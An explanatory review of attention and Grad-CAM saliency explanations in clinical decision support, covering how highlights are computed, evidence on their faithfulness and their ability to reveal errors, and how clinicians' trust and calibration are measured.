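# Attention and saliency explanations in clinical decision support: effects on clinicians' trust and calibration, and how trust is measured

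## What attention maps show and what calibrated trust means

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk or a dose. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces it from the rule-based programs of the late 1950s to current systems, which learn from large collections of health records and images. Learned models can be accurate, but they consist of millions of numbers that no doctor can interpret. Many developers therefore add an explanation to the advice. A common kind is a highlight, which is coloured shading over the words or image regions that most affected the model's output. Developers hope highlights will help clinicians trust the tool when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

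*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) describes a typical attention display. The screen shows an intensive care patient's free-text admission note, with the chief complaint, medical history, medications and physical exam, next to a prediction of whether the patient will die in hospital. The 30 percent of words with the largest attention weights have a coloured background, which is darker for larger weights. A radiology tool might instead show a chest X-ray, the word "pneumonia" and a warm-coloured patch over one lung. The two screens look alike, but the colours usually come from different calculations.

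### How attention produces a highlight

Attention came into clinical models from machine translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a network that computes a new weighted average of the source sentence for each word it translates, so it does not have to compress the whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. The same calculation can be applied to a medical note.

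The network first turns each word into a vector h_i, a list of numbers that represents the word in its surroundings. A small trained function then gives each vector a score e_i. A formula called softmax converts the scores into weights:

a_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The network uses them to average the vectors, c = Σ_i a_i h_i, and a final layer turns c into a prediction. Training adjusts the scoring function together with the rest of the network to improve the predictions, and it doesn't need labels showing which words a doctor would have picked.

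Suppose a note contains three words, "intubated", "fever" and "stable", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so "intubated" gets the darkest shading. Suppose also that each word's vector is a single number, positive if it raises the predicted risk of death and negative if it lowers it: 1.5 for "intubated", 0.5 for "fever" and −1 for "stable". The weighted average is 1.03. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, converts this to a 74 percent predicted risk of death.

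If only the number for "intubated" changed, to −1.5, the predicted risk would fall to 28 percent, but the shading would stay the same. An attention weight sets how much a word counts in the average. Whether the word raises or lowers the predicted risk depends on its vector, which the screen does not show. The weights are also relative. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same three weights as 2, 1 and 0, and because the weights must add up to 1, some word always gets the highest weight, even in a note with nothing useful in it. A rule that shades 30 percent of the words will always shade 120 words in a 400-word note.

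The designers of clinical attention models knew about the first of these problems. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, predicted heart failure from the visit records of about 264,000 patients. Their model runs in five steps:

1. It turns each past visit into a vector.
2. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, goes through the visits from latest to earliest and produces one softmax weight per visit.
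3. A second such network produces a set of weights for the individual coordinates of each visit's vector.
4. The model multiplies each vector by both kinds of weight and adds up the results.
5. A final layer makes the prediction.

Choi and colleagues pointed out that the visit weight shows which visit was influential but not why. They therefore derived a contribution for each diagnosis, drug or procedure code by combining both kinds of weight with the weights of the final layer. This contribution can be positive or negative, so unlike the visit weights alone, it can distinguish evidence for heart failure from evidence against it.

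Another complication is that an attention weight may not apply to a single word. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, gave their model a separate set of attention weights for each of nearly 9,000 billing codes. For the code "aneurysm of other visceral artery", the model picked out a passage about coil embolization, a way of blocking a damaged artery, and a physician judged the passage informative. But the weights in this model apply to overlapping windows of ten words, because an earlier layer blends neighbouring words. In the larger language networks now common, the blending goes much further. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, caution against reading medical attention maps as direct contributions of the input because the weights apply to internal representations, which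 may already mix information from many parts of the record. A heavy weight on the word "with", for example, may reflect information from elsewhere in the note that the network has stored at that position.

### How Grad-CAM produces a heatmap

Most heatmaps on medical images do not come from attention weights. The most widely used method for images in the literature that Gambetti and colleagues reviewed is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed for convolutional networks. Such a network passes an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid with high values wherever its pattern appears. By the last convolutional layer, the patterns are fairly abstract, such as parts of objects, but the grid still records where they are.

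Grad-CAM starts after the network has made its prediction. The user chooses a class, for instance pneumonia, and the method takes the network's raw score y for that class. For each cell of each feature map A_k it computes a gradient, which is the rate at which y would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over the Z cells of a map gives the map one weight:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A_k(i,j)

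The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with every negative value set to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k)

For example, two feature maps might have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. The first has a value of 4 in a cell over the left lower lung, and the second has a value of 3 in a cell over the heart. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 2.0 and −0.6. The ReLU turns −0.6 into zero, so the finished picture has a bright patch over the lung and nothing over the heart. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and the maps located objects less well without this step. As a result, a clinician looking at the picture can't distinguish a region that counted against pneumonia from one that had no influence.

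The map is also coarser than it looks on screen. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it was a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretched smoothly over the whole image. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a small nodule and its surroundings may share one cell.

Attention weights are part of the prediction, because the model uses them to compute the average that produces its output. Grad-CAM is calculated afterwards on a finished network, so it needs no retraining and does not affect the prediction. It can also draw a separate map for each class, such as one for "pneumonia" and another for "no finding" on the same X-ray, whereas many attention models have a single set of weights for all their outputs (the billing-code model is an exception). Grad-CAM keeps only what raised the chosen score, while a large attention weight can go with evidence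 for or against an output. Being part of the model does not make attention the more accurate explanation. In the small example above, a reader could not use the weights to tell a 74 percent risk from a 28 percent one.

### Three things called "attention"

Researchers use "attention map" for true attention weights, for almost any heatmap, and for a record of where a person looked. For example, *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) uses the term loosely for Grad-CAM images of chest X-rays, and also compares its model's predicted heatmaps with radiologists' gaze. The review *When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (2024) more carefully separates eye-movement maps from class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM.

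Radiologists' gaze maps, Grad-CAM maps and a network's built-in attention maps differ even for one image and one model, so a reader who takes "attention map" to mean all three will mix up pictures that score differently. Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, recorded the eye movements of five radiologists on 91 chest X-rays. They compared these with Grad-CAM maps and with attention maps from a network that had attention built in. Radiologists mostly look at the lungs, so a plain outline of the lung region matched a radiologist's gaze as well as colleagues' gaze did (correlations of 0.64 and 0.63), which made the raw comparison nearly useless. The researchers then subtracted the similarity to an average gaze pattern. On this corrected score, where zero means no better than chance, the network's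 two attention maps got −0.03 and −0.01. The best Grad-CAM map from the same network got 0.03, the same as the radiologists among themselves. It would be rash to conclude that Grad-CAM maps match radiologists' gaze, because these numbers are tiny and, on a second measure, the radiologists agreed with each other clearly better than any heatmap agreed with them.

This matters for studies of clinicians because an experiment in which doctors saw Grad-CAM heatmaps is evidence about Grad-CAM heatmaps, even if they have a different name in the paper's title.

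### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust in the way usual in this field, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means whether the clinician follows, partly follows or rejects the advice.

Lee and See distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because factors other than trust also affect whether people rely on a tool. A doctor may trust a tool but have no time to open it. Another may have little faith in it but follow it anyway because disagreeing takes more effort. Consistent with this, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers to a questionnaire about relying on an AI system correlated only moderately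 with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

People can trust and rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and paper mill workers who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. When a system gives advice, accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, adopt a definition in which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Researchers can measure how often people do this, for instance with two ratios called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

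A hypothetical case shows why more trust is not enough. A tool judges whether patients have pneumonia and is right for 80 in 100. A doctor follows 60 percent of its advice, whether correct or wrong, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The doctor is right about 56 patients, 48 from following correct advice and 8 from rejecting wrong advice. Then the tool gains an attractive heatmap, and the doctor trusts it more and follows 80 percent of its advice. The doctor is now right about 68 patients, which looks like a success for the heatmap even though the doctor is no better at telling correct advice from wrong.

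Then the hospital starts to use the tool on portable bedside X-rays, where it is right for only 40 patients in 100. At the old level of trust, the doctor would have been right about 48 of them. With the heatmap, the number is 44. In both settings, the heatmap made the doctor more willing to agree with the tool. If it had instead helped the doctor tell good advice from bad, so that the doctor followed 80 percent of the good advice and only 30 percent of the bad, the doctor would have been right about 78 patients in the first setting and 74 in the second. When an experiment uses only a fairly accurate tool and reports only total accuracy, researchers can easily mistake a heatmap that just increases agreement for one that helps doctors judge the advice.

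Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If a tool is 80 percent accurate and a doctor gives it 80 percent trust for every patient, the doctor's trust is well calibrated overall but has no resolution. Highlights are supposed to improve resolution, since a single line of text could tell clinicians the tool's overall accuracy.

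Confidence calibration concerns the clinician's own decisions. If a dermatologist is 80 percent sure of each of 50 diagnoses, about 40 of them should be correct. If only 30 are, the dermatologist is overconfident, and this can happen whether the dermatologist trusts a tool, distrusts it, or uses none. The two kinds of calibration affect each other. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) cites earlier findings that people who are confident in a first decision are less likely to change it after advice. Overconfidence could therefore keep a doctor from accepting a correction, even if the doctor judges the tool accurately.

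### From the highlight to the decision

The argument for showing highlights is that they let clinicians see what the model used, compare it with medical knowledge, judge whether the model had good grounds, and then follow or reject its advice. Jin and colleagues argue nearly the same thing when they write that interpretable models let users evaluate a model's decision making before they accept or reject a recommendation. Selvaraju and colleagues had a similar aim and tested part of it. They found that untrained people who saw Grad-CAM explanations could pick out the stronger of two networks even when both made the same prediction. This result concerns which network deserves more trust in general, whereas a clinician with one tool and one patient has to decide whether a particular piece of advice is wrong.

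Each link can fail on its own, and researchers can test each one. The first depends on faithfulness, which is how far an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Researchers can test faithfulness through experiments on the model, without involving clinicians, as in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) and *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026).

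*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) argues that a ranked list of variables can be mathematically faithful and still not give clinicians the account of the disease process that they use to check a prediction. Heatmaps have the same weakness. A bright patch over the left lower lung could come from a model that correctly found pneumonia there or from one that mistook a collapsed segment for pneumonia. The clinician sees the location but has to guess the reasoning. The clinician may also judge the highlight by its plausibility, meaning how reasonable it looks, even though a wrong prediction can come with a very reasonable-looking patch.

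Testing the last link requires human participants and advice that is sometimes wrong. Few of these participants are clinicians. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports such a test, with explanations in plain language instead of heatmaps. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice, and participants overrode incorrect advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them. If most of the advice were right, the doctor with the pneumonia tool would likewise do better overall by agreeing more readily.

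## Whether the highlighted evidence reveals the model's reasons and errors

Suppose the pneumonia tool that is right about 80 patients in 100 produces heatmaps that look reasonable to the doctor for 90 percent of its correct predictions and 90 percent of its wrong ones. Then 90 patients have a reasonable-looking map, and the tool is right about 72 of them, which is still 80 percent. The map therefore doesn't help the doctor judge whether the prediction for an individual patient is right. If the maps looked reasonable for only 30 percent of the wrong predictions, 78 patients would have a reasonable-looking map, and the tool would be right about 72 of them, or 92 percent. It would be right about only 8 of the 22 patients with an odd-looking map, or 36 percent, which is a large enough difference for the doctor to act on.

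A highlight can improve calibration case by case only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. A faithful map can expose only errors that come from using the wrong part of the input, though developers expect faithfulness to make highlights differ in this way. If the model mistakes a collapsed lung segment for pneumonia, even a perfectly faithful map will highlight the right area and look correct.

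### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. People judge its plausibility instead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model is correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

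A saliency map can be faithful or plausible without being both. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using the patient information in the background of the image. A map that highlighted this information would be faithful, even though it would look absurd beside an outline of the tumour. Highlights are most useful in such cases, because the absurd map exposes a broken model. Conversely, a method that always drew a soft blob over the lungs would look sensible on any chest X-ray but provide no information about the model.

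A heatmap can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Good decisions by users therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful. But to build this system on purpose, a developer would have to know which predictions were wrong, and could then simply display a warning. In practice, the case for heatmaps rests on faithfulness. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022), which draws on a study of clinical users, recommends explanations that are faithful, so that users form an accurate picture of the AI, and whose plausibility users can judge, so that they can catch errors.

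### The 2019 dispute over attention

In a well-known 2019 debate, researchers argued over whether attention weights are faithful. The debate concerned recurrent networks, which have since largely been replaced by transformers, the design behind current language models. But it established what a critic or defender of attention has to show.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this on film reviews, news and question answering, and on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. The clinical tasks were to recognise diabetes and to tell chronic from acute anaemia.

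They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting one word at a time. On the clinical tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a simpler network that did not mix neighbouring words, it was between 0.68 and 0.81. They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. Very often the prediction barely changed. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the network's output was 0.01 both times.

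Different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction when a recurrent network blends the words of a note. Suppose that after blending, the numbers for "intubated", "fever" and "stable" are 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Any set of attention weights then gives an average between 0.9 and 1.1, and a predicted risk between 71 and 75 percent, whichever word is shaded darkest. Jain and Wallace suspected that such blending explained their results. They also found an exception relevant to medicine. When the network had detected diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary indicated the diagnosis.

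Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights that someone swaps in by hand, separately for each text, do not belong to any model that training could produce. They also held that attention offers an explanation rather than the only one, and that the existence of another does not make it false. They proposed four tests:

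- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to weight all words equally. On diabetes, the F1 score (which combines how many true cases a model finds with how many of its positive calls are right) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one news dataset it went from 0.964 to 0.960. Where attention hardly helps, shuffling it proves little.
- **Repeated training.** They trained the same network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a good deal between runs.
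- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes it scored 0.753 with the borrowed weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights did carry information about which words matter.
- **A trained rival.** They trained a whole second network to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It matched the original F1 score on diabetes with clearly different weights. When they lent weights from a rival network to the simple network, however, its diabetes score was only 0.503. On anaemia the rival's weights worked as well as the originals.

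The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist and warned researchers against treating attention as the only correct explanation of a prediction. This concession matters more to a doctor than the rest of the argument, because two networks that make nearly the same predictions can highlight different words, and the doctor sees only one set of highlights.

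In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain and Wallace, with Ramin Mohammadi, then repeated the tests on longer clinical notes from MIMIC-III and from the files of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Mass General Hospital. The five tasks were predicting readmission, death within a year, 25 acute conditions, complications of hip surgery and complications of knee surgery. Attention improved the predictions, raising the area under the curve (AUC) by 0.08 to 0.13. The AUC is roughly the chance that a model ranks a patient with the outcome above one without it. But attention explained the predictions no better than in the earlier tests. Correlations between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, and in most cases very different weights left the prediction unchanged.

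They also replaced the learned weights with weights taken from a logistic regression, a simple model with one coefficient per word. The AUC for predicting death within a year fell from 0.83 to 0.80, and the AUC for knee complications rose from 0.79 to 0.81, although the shading could look quite different. The logistic regression on its own scored 0.82 for death and 0.80 for knee complications. A hospital that wanted word-level reasons in 2019 could have read them from that model's coefficients with almost no loss of accuracy.

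Researchers never settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides argued mainly from experiments, and cites later work in which the answer depends heavily on the task. Jacovi and Goldberg thought the yes-or-no question was unproductive because every explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find a counterexample. They asked researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

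### How attention compares with other methods now

The most thorough recent measurement comes from pathology. Digital tissue slides are so large that software cuts each one into thousands of patches, which a model combines into one prediction for the slide. Pathology papers usually display the model's attention weights as a heatmap over the slide. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these heatmaps reflect the model, using a procedure called patch flipping.

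They rank the patches of a slide by heatmap score and divide them into 100 groups. They remove the groups one by one, starting with the lowest-ranked, and record the model's prediction after each removal. Then they start again and remove the highest-ranked groups first. If the map is faithful, the prediction should hold up for a long time in the first run and collapse quickly in the second. The score is the difference between the average predictions in the two runs:

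faithfulness = average (lowest removed first) − average (highest removed first)

If the averages were 0.8 and 0.3, the score would be 0.5, while a random ranking should score about zero. The procedure needs no expert labels. Deletion tests often black out part of an image, which gives the model a kind of picture it has never seen. These models accept any number of patches, so the researchers avoid this problem by leaving some out.

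They compared six methods in 60 settings, made up of ten datasets, two ways of encoding patches and three model designs. For each slide they ranked the methods, with a random map as a seventh competitor. Three did well:

| Method | How it scores a patch | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Runs the model on that patch alone | 1.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs | 2.1 |
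| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients as the input moves from a baseline to its real values | 2.8 |

Attention and two simple gradient methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and attention was often hard to tell from the random map. Attention was more competitive in classification tasks than in predicting survival or a continuous score. Single and relevance propagation both beat attention by a wide margin. The test removes patches, which could favour Single because it works the same way, but relevance propagation does not.

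Attention maps also failed to show whether evidence raised or lowered the model's score, as in the example of the three-word note. In a model that predicted a DNA-repair defect in breast cancer, the attention map had this problem even though it marked much the same tissue as the better methods. In a kidney cancer survival model, the attention map marked considerably different tissue from those methods.

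Attention weights can still be useful as input to other methods. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* tested a method that multiplies attention maps by gradients before combining them. On hospital records, it was more faithful than a random baseline in all six combinations of model and task, and more faithful than integrated gradients in four. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around each prediction, was less faithful than the random baseline in three of nine combinations. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) combines the attention weights of models that write clinical summaries, and uses the result to cite sources and detect unsupported statements. Because both methods process the weights first, neither result supports a screen that shades words by their raw weights.

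### Whether heatmaps give away errors on chest X-rays

The standard earlier reference for radiology is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), often called CheXlocalize after its dataset. According to Harvard Medical School, the team led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta compared seven heatmap methods with human experts on ten conditions. The heatmaps located disease less well than the experts did, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. A badly placed heatmap may mean either that the model relied on the wrong part of the image or that the heatmap method misrepresented what a good model relied on.

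Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether the maps help to identify wrong predictions, which matters more for calibration. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each model checked every test X-ray for 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, making 303,768 decisions. There were many errors to detect, since between 47 and 66 percent of the findings that the models flagged were wrong, depending on the model and site.

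The brightest point of the convolutional network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5 percent of 520 findings at Stanford, compared with 38.1 percent for the transformer. Radiologists who marked one point per finding placed it inside the outline 88.8 percent of the time.

To score plausibility automatically, the researchers divided the share of the heat that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. If the chest fills 60 percent of the picture and holds 96 percent of the heat, the score is 1.6. Evenly spread heat scores 1. They then measured how well this score separated correct flags from wrong ones, again as an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For comparison they used the model's own confidence, meaning how far its output lay from the cut-off for flagging a finding. The last column below shows the effect of adding the heatmap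 score to an error detector built on confidence and on how consistently the model treated an image and its mirror image. These are the results for the convolutional network:

| Site | Heatmap score alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the heatmap score alone had an AUC between 0.52 and 0.54, and adding it changed the AUC by at most 0.005. After accounting for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. The measured changes were smaller than this or negative.

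The heatmap made the convolutional network's error detector worse in Hanoi. The detector had been tuned at NIH, where, after accounting for confidence, predictions were slightly more often wrong when the heatmap concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right. Much of this reversal probably reflects a different mix of findings. After the detector was retuned with local labels, the heatmap did not help identify wrong flags, but it helped somewhat with missed findings at Stanford and, for the convolutional network, in Hanoi.

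Why should the map add so little? For the convolutional network, part of the answer is algebra. This network averages each feature map A_k over its Z cells, multiplies the averages by fixed numbers v_k and adds a constant b to get the class score y. The Grad-CAM weight of each map is then v_k/Z, and before the method removes negative values, the cells of the heatmap add up to

Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k (v_k/Z) A_k(i,j) = y − b

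The heatmap is thus the class score distributed across the image. The location of the heat could still reveal errors, but a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence for disease, and that evidence appears in the chest, just as real disease does. The maps did depend on what the networks had learned, since they changed completely when the researchers randomised the final layer. They passed this basic check of faithfulness but still did not reveal the errors.

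Some errors were unrelated to which parts of the image the model used. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema fell from 42.4 percent to 0.8 percent because the cut-off from NIH was wrong for Stanford's images. The network still ranked patients with oedema fairly well.

The plausibility score is crude because it measures only whether the highlighting falls on the chest, while a radiologist can see whether a highlighted patch matches an actual opacity. Chapagai and colleagues did not test readers, so their result shows limits to what this kind of automatic check can add, but not what a radiologist might learn from the same image.

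### Judging a map by whether it looks right

Clinicians who find a map convincing are judging how plausible it looks, but on these X-rays the wrong flags were usually as anatomically plausible as the correct ones. A plausible map is therefore a poor reason to become more confident. Chapagai and colleagues also advise against being reassured by a good-looking heatmap, and cite a randomised study in which explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

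An odd-looking map is harder to interpret. The model may have used something irrelevant, the explanation method may have highlighted areas the model did not use, or the model may have found a real sign that the clinician does not know. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found possible examples when they examined a model that detects human papillomavirus (HPV) in slides of head and neck tumours. In one group of HPV-positive slides, many of which the model classified correctly, a pathologist found five with no typical sign of the virus. In another group, all from the tonsil, the model may have reached the correct answer by recognising the tonsil, where HPV-positive tumours are common, instead of the infection.

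A doctor who rejected the tool's advice whenever the map looked odd would also discard a large share of its correct findings. Among the findings that the convolutional network correctly flagged at Stanford, the brightest point lay outside the radiologists' outline about 31 percent of the time. For the transformer, it was about 85 percent. An odd map is therefore better treated as a reason to look at the X-ray again than as a reason to overrule the tool.

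## Measuring trust by asking clinicians

Asking clinicians is the most direct way to find out whether a highlight makes them trust a tool. Questionnaires are still the usual method in medical AI, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of about three decades of research, though more studies now also record what clinicians do with the advice. Questionnaires suit trust because it is an attitude, but nearly all the questions concern how much clinicians trust a tool rather than whether they trust it when they should.

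### The questionnaires

Many of the questions predate modern AI. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, reviewed existing scales for trust in automation and assembled two new ones for AI systems that explain their output. The table shows these two scales, two older ones and two other common approaches.

| Instrument | What it asks about | An item, paraphrased | Scoring |
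|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Automation scale (Jian and colleagues, 2000) | The system: 7 items on trust, 5 on distrust | This system makes me cautious | 1 to 7 per item, averaged after reversing the distrust items |
| Madsen and Gregor's scale (2000) | Reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment, with 5 items each | When I am unsure, I go with the system's answer over my own | Varies, as reports of the scale don't say how to administer it |
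| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) | The explanation: 8 items | The explanation is detailed enough | 1 to 5 per item, for a total of 8 to 40 |
| Trust items (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) | The tool: 8 items | I can count on the tool always to be right | 1 to 5 per item, for a total of 8 to 40 |
| Technology acceptance questionnaires | Usefulness, ease of use and intention to use | The tool would make me better at my job | Often 1 to 7 per item, averaged by topic |
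| Single rating | Whatever the researcher wants to know after each case | This explanation made me trust the prediction more | Often five points, from disagree to agree |

Jian and colleagues grouped words that people associate with trust and turned the groups into a scale of 12 statements. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tried the scale on a medical tool, though with members of the US public instead of clinicians. Ninety people read a short description of a diagnosis app. Average trust was 4.66 out of 7 among those who read that the app performed well and 2.66 among those who read that it performed badly. Scores on the scale therefore reflect accuracy when people have been told about it, but a clinician looking at a heatmap usually has to work out whether the tool is right.

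Madsen and Gregor wrote their scale for intelligent decision aids, which brings it closer to clinical use. Rong, Castner and colleagues (2022), in *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System*, used one adapted item for each of the scale's five factors. Five professionals each received six chest X-rays with the model's diagnosis and its probabilities for 13 findings, such as an enlarged heart, but no heatmaps. Their overall trust score was 3.2 out of 5, which the researchers read as a tendency to trust the model. But the professionals agreed with only 46.4 percent of its diagnoses, although the model was 74.1 percent accurate in testing.

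Hoffman and colleagues checked their scales only modestly. For the satisfaction scale, 35 people at a research meeting judged whether each item was essential, and eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The published scale only goes up to 40, so the volunteers evidently used a different version or scoring rule. To justify the trust items, Hoffman and colleagues relied mainly on the items' similarity to those in older scales.

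Technology acceptance questionnaires go back to a model that Fred Davis published in 1989 to predict whether people would adopt new software. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) counts them as measures of trust and cites an imaging study that used one to evaluate saliency maps. But a radiologist may want to use a tool because it saves time, yet not trust it enough to stop checking every result.

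Single ratings are the quickest to collect. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom a model had flagged as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, they saw three explanations in random order: scores for how much each measurement contributed, a list of changes that would lower the predicted risk, and an if-then rule. After each explanation, they rated their agreement that it had increased their trust in the predictions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The contribution scores, which most resemble a highlight, averaged 0.54, and the other two explanations averaged 0.37 and 0.30.

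### Trust in what?

The longer scales measure trust in the system as a whole. A doctor who generally trusts an X-ray tool may still reject its reading of one badly positioned film, and a questionnaire at the end of the session won't show this. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommended measuring trust repeatedly, including after individual cases. Jian's scale has twelve items, which is too many to ask repeatedly, so McGrath and colleagues developed a three-item version. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, found that existing instruments covered trust in technology in general and perceived trustworthiness. They wrote a new scale about AI health advice, but it is for the public.

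Satisfaction with an explanation differs from trust in the advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about short patient cases before and after seeing a tool's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart (which shows how much each variable raised or lowered the prediction), or with the chart and a clinical interpretation. Among residents, the average satisfaction score was 19.4 with the advice alone, 26.6 with the chart and 31.6 with the interpretation added. The trust score, which has the same range, rose less, from 25.7 to 28.8 and then 31.0. Satisfaction rose partly because the first version contained no explanation. Both scores correlated with acceptance of the advice.

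People can also be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) mentions an experiment in which users lowered their ratings after a test of their mental model (their picture of how the system works). Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six kinds of AI output.

Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses is distinct from their trust in the tool. A heatmap might lead a radiologist to look again at the base of a lung and see an obvious pneumonia. The radiologist would then be more confident in the diagnosis, but may not think any better of the tool. Ud Din and colleagues put trust and confidence into one category in their review, which makes it hard to tell which of them an explanation changed. In one study they reviewed, explanations raised confidence both when the AI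 was correct and when it was wrong. If the study asked clinicians about their own decisions, this would be a failure of confidence calibration, which a question about trust in the tool might have missed.

### Why a higher average is not better calibration

Suppose clinicians estimate how many of a tool's next 100 answers will be right, and a heatmap raises their average estimate from 60 to 75. If the tool is right 80 times in 100, the average estimate has moved closer to the truth. If it is right 55 times, the error has grown from 5 points to 20. A researcher who knows only that the average rose by 15 points can't tell which of these has happened.

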